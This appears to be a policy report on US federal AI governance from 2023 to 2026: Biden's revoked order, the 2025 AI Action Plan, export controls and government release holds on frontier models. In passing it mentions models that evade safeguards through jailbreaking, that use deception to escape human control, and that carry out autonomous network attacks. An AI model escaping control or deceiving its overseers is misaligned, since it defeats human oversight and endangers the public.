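# The 2025 US turn to AI acceleration and government control over when AI models are released

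## What a release hold is and who can impose one

A release hold is a period in which a developer or a government keeps a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model from the public, or from most users, for a stated reason. In the United States, the question of who may impose one became pressing in 2026, when companies built models that could carry out much of a network break-in on their own. The federal government had spent the previous year removing constraints on AI. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that July his administration published an AI Action Plan whose theme was winning a race. This race framing makes staying ahead of China the main aim of AI policy, so it treats delay as a loss. That seemed to leave little room for ordering a model off the market, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive that took one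 company's two newest models offline.

The dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead other American developers. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

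### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through large clusters of chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it produces useful answers. Company staff and outside evaluators then measure what the model can do and try to get around its safeguards, which engineers call jailbreaking.

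The federal government takes part in this testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that was first called the AI Safety Institute and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The office tests models by agreement with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. Those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results.

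Many developers then open a limited preview to a small group of organisations, often called trusted partners, before general release. Most leading American models stay on the developer's servers after general release, and customers send requests over the internet, often through a programming interface (API). The developer can cut off one customer, or all of them, within hours. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Nobody can withdraw the model after that, so a hold only works if it comes before release.

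Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider three points at which a government could require approval for an AI model: training, the release of weights, and access through an API. They use older regulators as examples. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through several stages before a company may sell it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives separate permission to build a reactor and to run it. Refusing approval for training would prevent a model from being made. A release hold applies to a finished model, and can come before the limited preview, between the preview and general release, or after general release as a withdrawal.

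### Why hacking ability makes timing matter

Software makers and criminals both want to use capable models to find flaws in software. If a program's maker finds them first, it can repair them before anyone exploits them, but if an attacker does, every organisation that runs the program is open to attack.

By May 2026 Anthropic was warning that frontier models may "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, quotes the warning and calls the concern legitimate, though he opposes government approval of releases. Outside testing supported the warning. According to Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that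 would take people 20 hours.

Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Frazier, a legal scholar, worry most that developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against it. Small businesses, nonprofits and local governments are the least able to catch up. A hold would give defenders time to reach cyber readiness, meaning they have found and fixed enough weaknesses to withstand attacks that use the new model, but it would not ensure that anyone did the work.

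Ball and Frazier set out how that could work. A developer would lend its model to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI's tests showed a threat to critical infrastructure or public bodies, it would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend their networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, a federal response fund would become available to pay for vulnerability assessments and threat hunting. The plan's weak point is the length of the window, because Ball and Frazier don't estimate how long the repairs would take, and a small city's computer staff may well need more than three weeks.

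### Mandated holds, voluntary windows and ad hoc holds

Release holds differ in who imposes them and under what rule. Sometimes the developer decides alone, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept Mythos from general release and gave it to selected organisations. The developer can end such a hold whenever it likes.

A mandated hold is a release hold that a law or published rule requires of every developer. Drug approval works this way. The US has no federal equivalent for AI. The clearest example is a bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, under which a new federal department would license AI laboratories and authorise advanced development, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. The strictest form is preclearance, or licensing, under which no model may be released until the government approves it.

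A voluntary window is a period before a model's wider release when the government can access it if the developer agrees. Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for a 30-day window.

An ad hoc hold is a release hold that the government obtains for one model by directive or request, without a published general rule. The clearest case is the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, two weeks after that letter OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. This was also an ad hoc hold, though OpenAI could in principle have refused.

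### What Congress could require

Congress has the strongest legal basis for mandating a hold. It can pass a statute that requires a licence for release, and the main legal obstacle would then be the First Amendment, which protects speech from government censorship.

Mark and Scher, who regard approval rules as sound policy, think a careful statute would survive a free-speech challenge. Much of their reasoning draws on a 1990s case in which a researcher named Bernstein challenged rules requiring a licence to export his encryption program. A federal district court accepted that his software was speech, but the appeals court declined to say the same of object code, the version that only a machine can use. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat model weights like object code, because no human reads them, and to give more protection to the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. Even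 where speech is involved, courts can accept a licensing scheme that has clear standards and prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify any refusal. Their view remains a forecast, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

A more practical worry is that rulemaking is slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together, these steps can add up to eight months to the time spent drafting. Mark and Scher warn that a rule could arrive too late for the newest model, and they urge Congress to exempt an AI regulator from part of the procedure.

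Several proposals from late 2026 would let developers release models without preclearance but give the government a way to stop them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's narrower draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted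 a blocking power. None of these proposals was close to becoming law by 4 December, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

### What the president can do without Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only where a statute already gives the government power over that company, and courts have become stricter about when a statute does so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political weight. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's own reading of its statute.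 Mark and Scher are certain that approval rules for AI would count as a major question.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president steer industry for national defence. Under President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Commerce Department used it to demand reports on training and safety tests from developers of powerful models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces that demand to section 705 of the Act, a power to collect information that the department had mostly used to survey defence industries. A reporting requirement does not by itself delay a release, because a company can report and release its model on the same day.

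Title I of the Act, which lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials, comes closer to a hold. The Institute sketches how officials might turn it into a partial licence, by allotting scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions or by ordering other companies to put different work first. It considers this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Mark and Scher see a worse mismatch, because Congress wrote the Act to secure things the government needs. They argue that weights are hardly scarce, since anyone who holds them can copy them. No court has settled the matter, because nobody sued over the 2023 order before Trump rescinded it. Congress must also renew the Act regularly. When the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* appeared, most powers under the existing Act were due to lapse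 on 30 September 2026.

A milder option is for the government to require a safety review in its purchasing contracts, though a developer could avoid this by giving up federal business. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad control over transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency, but it exempts "informational materials", and lawyers disagree about whether a model or its answers are covered by that exemption.

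Export-control law has proved the most powerful of these tools. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The bureau can also immediately require a single company to get a licence, without public notice or comment, by sending it what officials call an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about chips for China and Russia.

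This power has two limits on paper. It applies to foreign persons, so it doesn't let the government directly control what Americans use. It also generally excludes software that is already public without restriction, which seems to exempt open-weight models once they are released. The first limit can disappear in practice. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so an order about foreigners led it to cut off everyone.

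### Whether the executive can require approval

The argument that the president cannot impose general preclearance predates the June order. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority for mandatory vetting on a Lawfare podcast in May, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. In their article, Ball and Frazier dismiss the emergency-powers and communications laws because courts would likely reject the readings required, and they find no clear basis in the Defense Production Act. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues more bluntly that judges would immediately block a permit scheme without a plausible statutory basis, and that even a Supreme Court majority aligned with Trump would not rush to approve one. Mark and Scher agree that the authority does not yet exist, and their view carries some weight because they would welcome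 the rules.

The best reply comes from Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who calls export-control law a "facially plausible" basis for the June directive but asks what exactly the government would be controlling. Model weights fit the law most clearly because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the developer's servers, so controlling only the weights would affect foreign employees and not ordinary customers. Particular answers from the model might qualify if they contained information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool. It is doubtful whether the law covers remote use of the whole model, which is the case that matters for a hold. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient.

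Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether giving foreign nationals access to a model counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A customer who types a question and reads a reply never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could respond that foreign rivals can distill a model by questioning it at great scale and training their own on the replies. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with much labor, yet the rules leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The letter also fit its legal basis poorly, because Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries and applied it to all foreign nationals. A lawsuit of 23 June contests the department's theory.

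The sceptics have the stronger legal argument about a general rule. Even on the broadest reading, an "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it and regulates only foreign access. A standing requirement for all developers would need more than such a letter, and in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the one rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

The reply is much stronger as an account of the government's power in practice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, yet Anthropic complied within hours. Breaking export rules can bring civil and criminal penalties, so a company that doubts a letter's legality will usually comply before contesting it, and a hold of a few weeks can end before a judge rules on it. Two think tanks reach conclusions that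 don't depend on the letter being lawful. The liberal Center for American Progress concludes that the administration built what amounts to a licensing system without asking Congress, and the libertarian Cato Institute finds that the same arrangements have most of the faults of a formal vetting regime.

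## The 2023 executive order and its revocation in January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The full text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects as varied as visas, tenant screening and robocalls. Most of it instructs federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order under the same title and classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

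Unlike the rest of the order, Section 4.2 directly required the companies that build the most powerful models to send the government information. No clause let the government delay a release, although the White House's description of the order suggested otherwise.

### What developers had to report

Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The term covered any model that had at least tens of billions of weights, was trained on broad data, worked in many contexts, and performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well.

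The order's examples of such tasks are helping people without expertise to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using deception to escape human control, and enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The last example fairly describes the models that arrived in 2026. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

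Nobody can be sure before training how dangerous a model will be, so Biden also set a threshold based on computing, which companies could check in advance. Until the Commerce Secretary chose other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

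Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. This applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, on machines in one data centre with fast links between them. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a training run on that scale would have taken longer.

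Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which specialists attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done to fix those flaws.

The order's testing requirement was weaker than it looks. It told companies to report how their models performed in tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until that guidance existed, they had to report only the results of tests they had already run in certain areas, including discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, so a company that had run no hacking tests had no results to report in that area. NIST's guidance on the misuse of these models had only reached a second draft when Biden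 left office, so the interim rule probably applied until the order was revoked.

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis". It set no deadline for reporting before a model's release and no waiting period after a report.

### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a one-off mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. On 11 September 2024, the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

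Under the proposal, a developer would notify the bureau every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects in Biden's order. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. The bureau left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. It also raised the networking speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

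Training runs and computing clusters, not releases, triggered these notices, so the government could have received a model's test results after the public got the model. For example, a developer planning to start a training run in September would have told the bureau by 15 April, almost five months ahead. If it finished training in November, tested the model in early December and released it before Christmas, its next notice would have been due on 15 January, and its answers about the tests might have arrived in mid-February, two months after the release. The bureau could have narrowed that gap by asking for the results sooner, because the Defense Production Act lets it demand information by subpoena as well as by regulation.

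Commerce justified the proposal mainly as industrial policy. Because the Act serves the national defence, the bureau argued that it needed to know which models were coming so it could judge whether makers of military equipment and security software could use them. It also wanted to learn whether the government should act "to stimulate development" of such models. The bureau raised safety because unreliable models would be dangerous in weapons and hostile states might use similar models. It said the reports would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures or safeguards against hostile states' use of them. It did not claim that the reports would help it decide whether a company could release a model.

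The Act also forbids officials to disclose confidential business information in the answers unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. That protects companies, but it would have made the reports a poor way to warn the hospitals, utilities and town governments that most need time to repair their software. Even if the bureau had learned that a new model was good at breaking into networks, it would have needed a presidential finding before passing on the details.

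The rule would have placed a light burden on companies. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to cross the thresholds, all of them wealthy, and estimated that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the work. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. The bureau also noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computing used for "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed at models that companies had yet to finish. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule by the time Trump took office.

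### Whether any clause allowed a delay

Much of the confusion began with the White House's own summary, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which claimed that the reporting measures would ensure that systems were "safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public". Good Morning America repeated the sentence in its coverage. A reader could easily have concluded that the government would check each model and hold back the unsafe ones. Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023) more accurately described a duty to share testing information that companies usually keep private.

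In the same fact sheet, the White House promised "rigorous standards" from NIST to ensure safety before release. In the order itself, Biden asked NIST for guidelines and best practices to promote consensus industry standards. Such guidelines are not binding, and the order set no penalty for developers that ignored them.

Several other clauses in the order concern release or access, but none gives the government power to delay a release. In section 4.4, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people build weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models involved. This is the closest the order comes to letting the government hold back a model, and it asks only for recommendations. Section 4.6 set up a public consultation on open-weight models. In July 2024, the Commerce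 Department office that ran it advised the government to monitor such models but not to restrict them for the time being.

Another clause of Biden's order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to stop doing business with foreign resellers that failed to report when foreign customers trained large AI models. The rules would have limited who could rent American computing power, but would not have affected when an American company released a model.

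In a separate part of the order, on defence against hackers, Biden gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software, and 270 days to report the results. The projects covered only the government's own systems and were not tied to when any company released its AI models.

The order's reporting requirement gave officials no power to impose a delay, but it could have helped them seek one informally. It would have shown them test results, including from companies that had never volunteered them, and an official worried by a result could have asked the company to wait. A company that depends on Washington for contracts and export licences has reasons to agree, and OpenAI agreed to something similar in June 2026. But the request would have rested on goodwill or on some other law, and officials could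 have made it on the basis of press reports alone.

### How Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He opened it with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy and gave no separate reason for dropping the rules on AI. According to the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day. The AI order is item (ggg), the fifty-ninth entry, in the list given in the US Code note reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

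Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148, but news stories often credit the order he signed three days later, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The wording of the later order contributes to the mistake. In it, Trump announced that he was revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", though a later section refers to Biden's order as already revoked. His letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March (White House, 2025) names Executive Order 14148 as the order that revoked it. He sent the letter under the laws on national emergencies, because Biden had relied on emergency powers for the rules on cloud computing.

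The January 23 order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which they published in July. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might conflict with or obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they could finish.

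In a fact sheet accompanying Trump's order, the White House accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". "Onerous" seems a poor description of the reporting duty, which would have taken each affected company a few hundred hours a year. Critics had a stronger argument about what Biden's order might lead to. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating deployment, let the Commerce Secretary change the thresholds without going to Congress, and used a Cold War statute on military supply to cover commercial software. Opponents of licensing could reasonably see the reports as groundwork for it, even though the order contained no licensing.

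Trump's order of January 23 names three purposes for American dominance in AI, which are "human flourishing", economic competitiveness and national security. Nothing in the order forbids agencies to delay a model for security reasons, and its closing section preserves the authority that statutes give to each department, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The race framing was therefore a statement of priorities, and an official who wanted to stop a dangerous release in 2026 would not have had to violate the order to do it. But the order gave every other official a ground for objecting, because any surviving measure from the Biden years now had to be judged by whether it obstructed American dominance.

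### What survived the revocation

Revoking an executive order does not automatically eliminate the documents and offices that agencies created under it. Trump addressed two of the documents directly, giving the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The office replaced both in April 2025. The new versions still required agencies to take precautions with AI in high-impact uses, such as decisions about people's benefits, and to stop using systems that did not comply. These rules let the government decline to use a model but did not affect its sale to anyone else.

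The AI Safety Institute also survived the revocation. Biden's order does not mention it. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST in November 2023 to do the kind of testing the order had assigned to NIST. The institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so revoking the order did not end them.

The legal power behind the reports also survived. The 2024 Federal Register notice traces the bureau's authority to the Defense Production Act and to Executive Order 13603, an earlier order that delegated that authority to Commerce. Trump's revocation removed Biden's instruction to survey AI companies, but the Commerce Secretary could still have sent them another compulsory survey while the Act remained in force.

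### From the Paris speech to CAISI

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about safety. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and advised governments to be suspicious when large companies asked for safety rules, because the rules might protect those companies from smaller rivals. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration. Many people were thinking about competition with China at the time, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model three weeks earlier.

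Vance added that safety concerns would not simply disappear, and his speech did not change any agency's powers. But it limited what officials could comfortably propose, since anyone in government who suggested holding back an American model in the spring of 2025 would have been publicly contradicting the vice president.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new name dropped the word "safety", but much of the work continued. Lutnick asked the centre to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also asked it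 to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome regulation abroad.

The change of name made little difference to when models were released. The institute had never been able to block a model, and neither could the centre, whose role grew only in 2026. But the centre kept the staff and agreements that the government would need once models became good at hacking. If Lutnick had closed the office, as some people expected, officials in 2026 would have been far less able to judge whether a new model should be held back.

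### The export rule on model weights

One measure from Biden's last days came close to licensing. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025). Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that it also put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The bureau again set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

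A developer with such a model would have needed a licence, or one of the rule's exceptions, before sending the weights abroad, for example to a data centre in another country. The government could have refused or delayed the licence, which would have given it real power over where a model could go, under a published rule that applied to every company. The rule would still not have controlled public release, because a company could have let the public use a model while keeping its weights on American servers. The rule also exempted open-weight models. That exemption fits poorly with the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities from foreigners, since a developer could have avoided the control by publishing the weights.

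The rule took effect immediately, but companies had 120 days from publication to comply, and a year for some provisions, according to BIS (2025). On 13 May, two days before the first deadline, the bureau, by then under Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the bureau also promised a replacement.

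The law firm Gibson Dunn had expected more continuity. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), it told clients that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate officials under Trump, and urged them to prepare for licences. The firm was wrong about the rule, but its broader prediction holds up better, because the Trump administration turned to export law in June 2026 when it wanted to restrict a model. By then, it had no published rule on weights to apply.

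### Powers lost and powers that never existed

The changes between January and May 2025 are easier to judge if the government's powers are set side by side.

| Power | Under Biden, by January 2025 | Under Trump, from mid-May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or delay the release of a finished model | None | None in any AI order or rule |
| Compel developers to hand over safety-test results | Yes, through the January 2024 survey | Statutory power remained, with no order to use it |
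| Receive quarterly notice of large training runs | A proposal only | No proposal in progress under the revoked order |
| Test a model before release | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent |
| License exports of advanced closed weights by general rule | Yes, with compliance due from 15 May 2025 | Bureau announced rescission and stopped enforcement |
| Require one company to get an export licence, by letter | Yes | Yes |

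The main loss from the revocation was the requirement that developers report their test results to the government. This mattered less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already agreed to let the government test their models, than for developers with no such agreement. Officials could no longer count on learning what those developers had found in their own tests. The agreements were also voluntary, so a company that fell out with the administration could stop sharing its models, and the order would no longer oblige it to report its results.

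If Trump had left Biden's order in place, the Commerce Department would have had a standing right in the spring of 2026 to ask every leading developer what its tests showed about hacking, which might have produced an earlier warning. To act on that warning, officials would still have needed the company's agreement or some other law. In June 2026, Trump returned to part of Biden's approach with an order of his own. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, although Trump made the government's access to models voluntary.

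## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 Trump's advisers published the plan he had ordered that January. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race", lists tasks for federal agencies. The administration put the number at more than 90, and *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, lists 103.

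The tasks fall under three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open-weight models, research and the use of AI in business and government. The second, on infrastructure, mainly covers data centres, chip factories and the electricity grid, with a few pages on cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports, controls on chips, and tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

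### Who wrote the plan

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, led the work and received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. Dean Ball, who joined the office in mid-April 2025, did most of the drafting. Ball later proposed, with Frazier, that developers lend new models to CAISI before release.

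Ball described the job in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving. OSTP controls no budget and has no formal power over agencies, but it "held the pen". Every agency sent in changes, and when two agencies disagreed, Ball settled it. In late May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, reorganised the National Security Council, and its AI work passed to Ball by default. Ball, a science adviser, therefore probably settled much of the wording on security too. Rubio signed the finished document with Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

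MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* reported that Ball announced his departure on 11 August, 19 days after the plan's publication. He told Lawfare that implementing a plan takes entirely different skills from drafting one. Implementation fell to the agencies, and the office overseeing them had 25 to 30 staff when he left.

### What force it had

The plan's signatories describe their objective as "to articulate policy recommendations", and Ball calls the plan "more of a report" than an executive order. Agencies could ignore its recommendations without breaking the law, and it placed no duty on any company. The AGORA database labels its copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), "enacted", which could mislead readers into thinking the plan was legally binding.

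Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. Space Daily reported that he did so to give parts of the strategy more legal weight, so his choice of parts is a fair guide to his priorities:

- One order speeds up federal permits for data centres and offers financial support to projects that need more than 100 megawatts of power or have $500 million from their main sponsor.
- Another sets up a Commerce Department programme to promote exports of American AI as a package of chips, cloud services, models and security tools.
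- The "woke AI" order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can comply by disclosing certain information about a model, such as its evaluations.

Only the last of these sets a test for finished models, and developers can still sell a model that fails it to anyone except the government. Trump signed no companion order on testing models for hacking ability or on protecting hospitals and utilities from such models.

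### How the drafters built the race

The introduction begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The signatories argue that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They conclude that America must win this race, as it won the space race. The cover quotation from Trump goes further and calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

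The president and his advisers repeated the message that week. At the launch Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to VOVWorld's *US President announces AI action plan* (2025). Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) press release, and Sacks (2025) wrote online that Trump had declared an AI race much as President Kennedy had declared the space race. Ford (2025) observed in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the policy treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. Anyone who accepts that view will consider speed itself a security measure and will see a hold on a model's release as harmful to security as well as to business.

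The argument is weaker when applied to the release of a single model. The AI Action Plan measures the race by the size of an ecosystem, which includes chips, data centres, software and the businesses that use them. Holding one model back for a month would hardly change its size. In a passage on business use of AI, the plan also says that the bottleneck "is not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption by large organisations. If this is right, a short hold on a new model delays something already in good supply. The argument would be stronger against a long hold, or a hold on every release, because customers might move to another supplier.

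The comparison with the space race doesn't rule out delay either. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crew on an Apollo spacecraft for about 20 months, and it still landed people on the Moon first. One difference is that NASA could stop its own programme without anyone's permission, whereas private companies are developing AI.

### What followed for rules, permits and exports

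The AI Action Plan concluded that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" because of the race. It objected to what Biden's 2023 order might have led to, saying the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It recommended asking businesses which federal rules got in their way, and reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years for legal theories that "unduly burden" AI. It also recommended that agencies with AI funding consider whether a state's AI laws might make that funding less effective.

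The plan's most relevant recommendation for release holds was that the Office of Management and Budget work with all agencies to revise or repeal any rule, guidance or agreement that "unnecessarily" hinders AI development or deployment. A mandated hold hinders deployment by design, so an official who proposed one would have had to convince colleagues that it was necessary, in an administration that had just declared a race.

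The infrastructure pillar of the AI Action Plan applies the same reasoning to construction. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The plan proposes exempting more data centres from full environmental review and opening federal land to them. It also suggests a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let builders start without notifying the government first. It sums up this approach as "Build, Baby, Build!" Because the plan sought to reduce prior approval requirements, it was unlikely to create a new one for releasing AI models.

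On exports, however, framing AI as a race led the drafters to ask for more government control. They called for tighter enforcement of the export limits on advanced chips, possibly with features that verify a chip's location, and for new controls on components of chip-making machines. They said nothing specific about controlling model weights, and they wanted to sell American models to any country willing to join an American alliance. Janet Egan, writing for CNAS (2025), a security think tank, saw this as a move from restricting technology to promoting it abroad. Even so, the drafters accepted that Washington could deny American technology to rivals to help win the race. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department used export law for its directive to Anthropic.

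### The security measures and the date of a release

The AI Action Plan discusses the decision to release a model only in its section on open-weight models. It describes whether to release a model at all, and whether to make its weights open or closed, as "fundamentally up to the developer." In context, this explains why the government would encourage open models without requiring them. The passage is also the closest the plan comes to a position on release holds, and it leaves the release date to the company.

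The AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models, which it describes as valuable to start-ups, academic researchers, and businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to an outside company. It also says the United States would benefit strategically if American models became the standard abroad. The plan proposes easier access to computing power for researchers and a campaign to get small businesses to use open models. It does not address whether developers should delay publishing weights that could help attackers.

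The third pillar of the AI Action Plan has a section on evaluation. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Because America leads in AI, it argues, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. It therefore calls for CAISI to test frontier models "in partnership with" their developers and to examine foreign systems for backdoors. It also calls for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that they can keep up.

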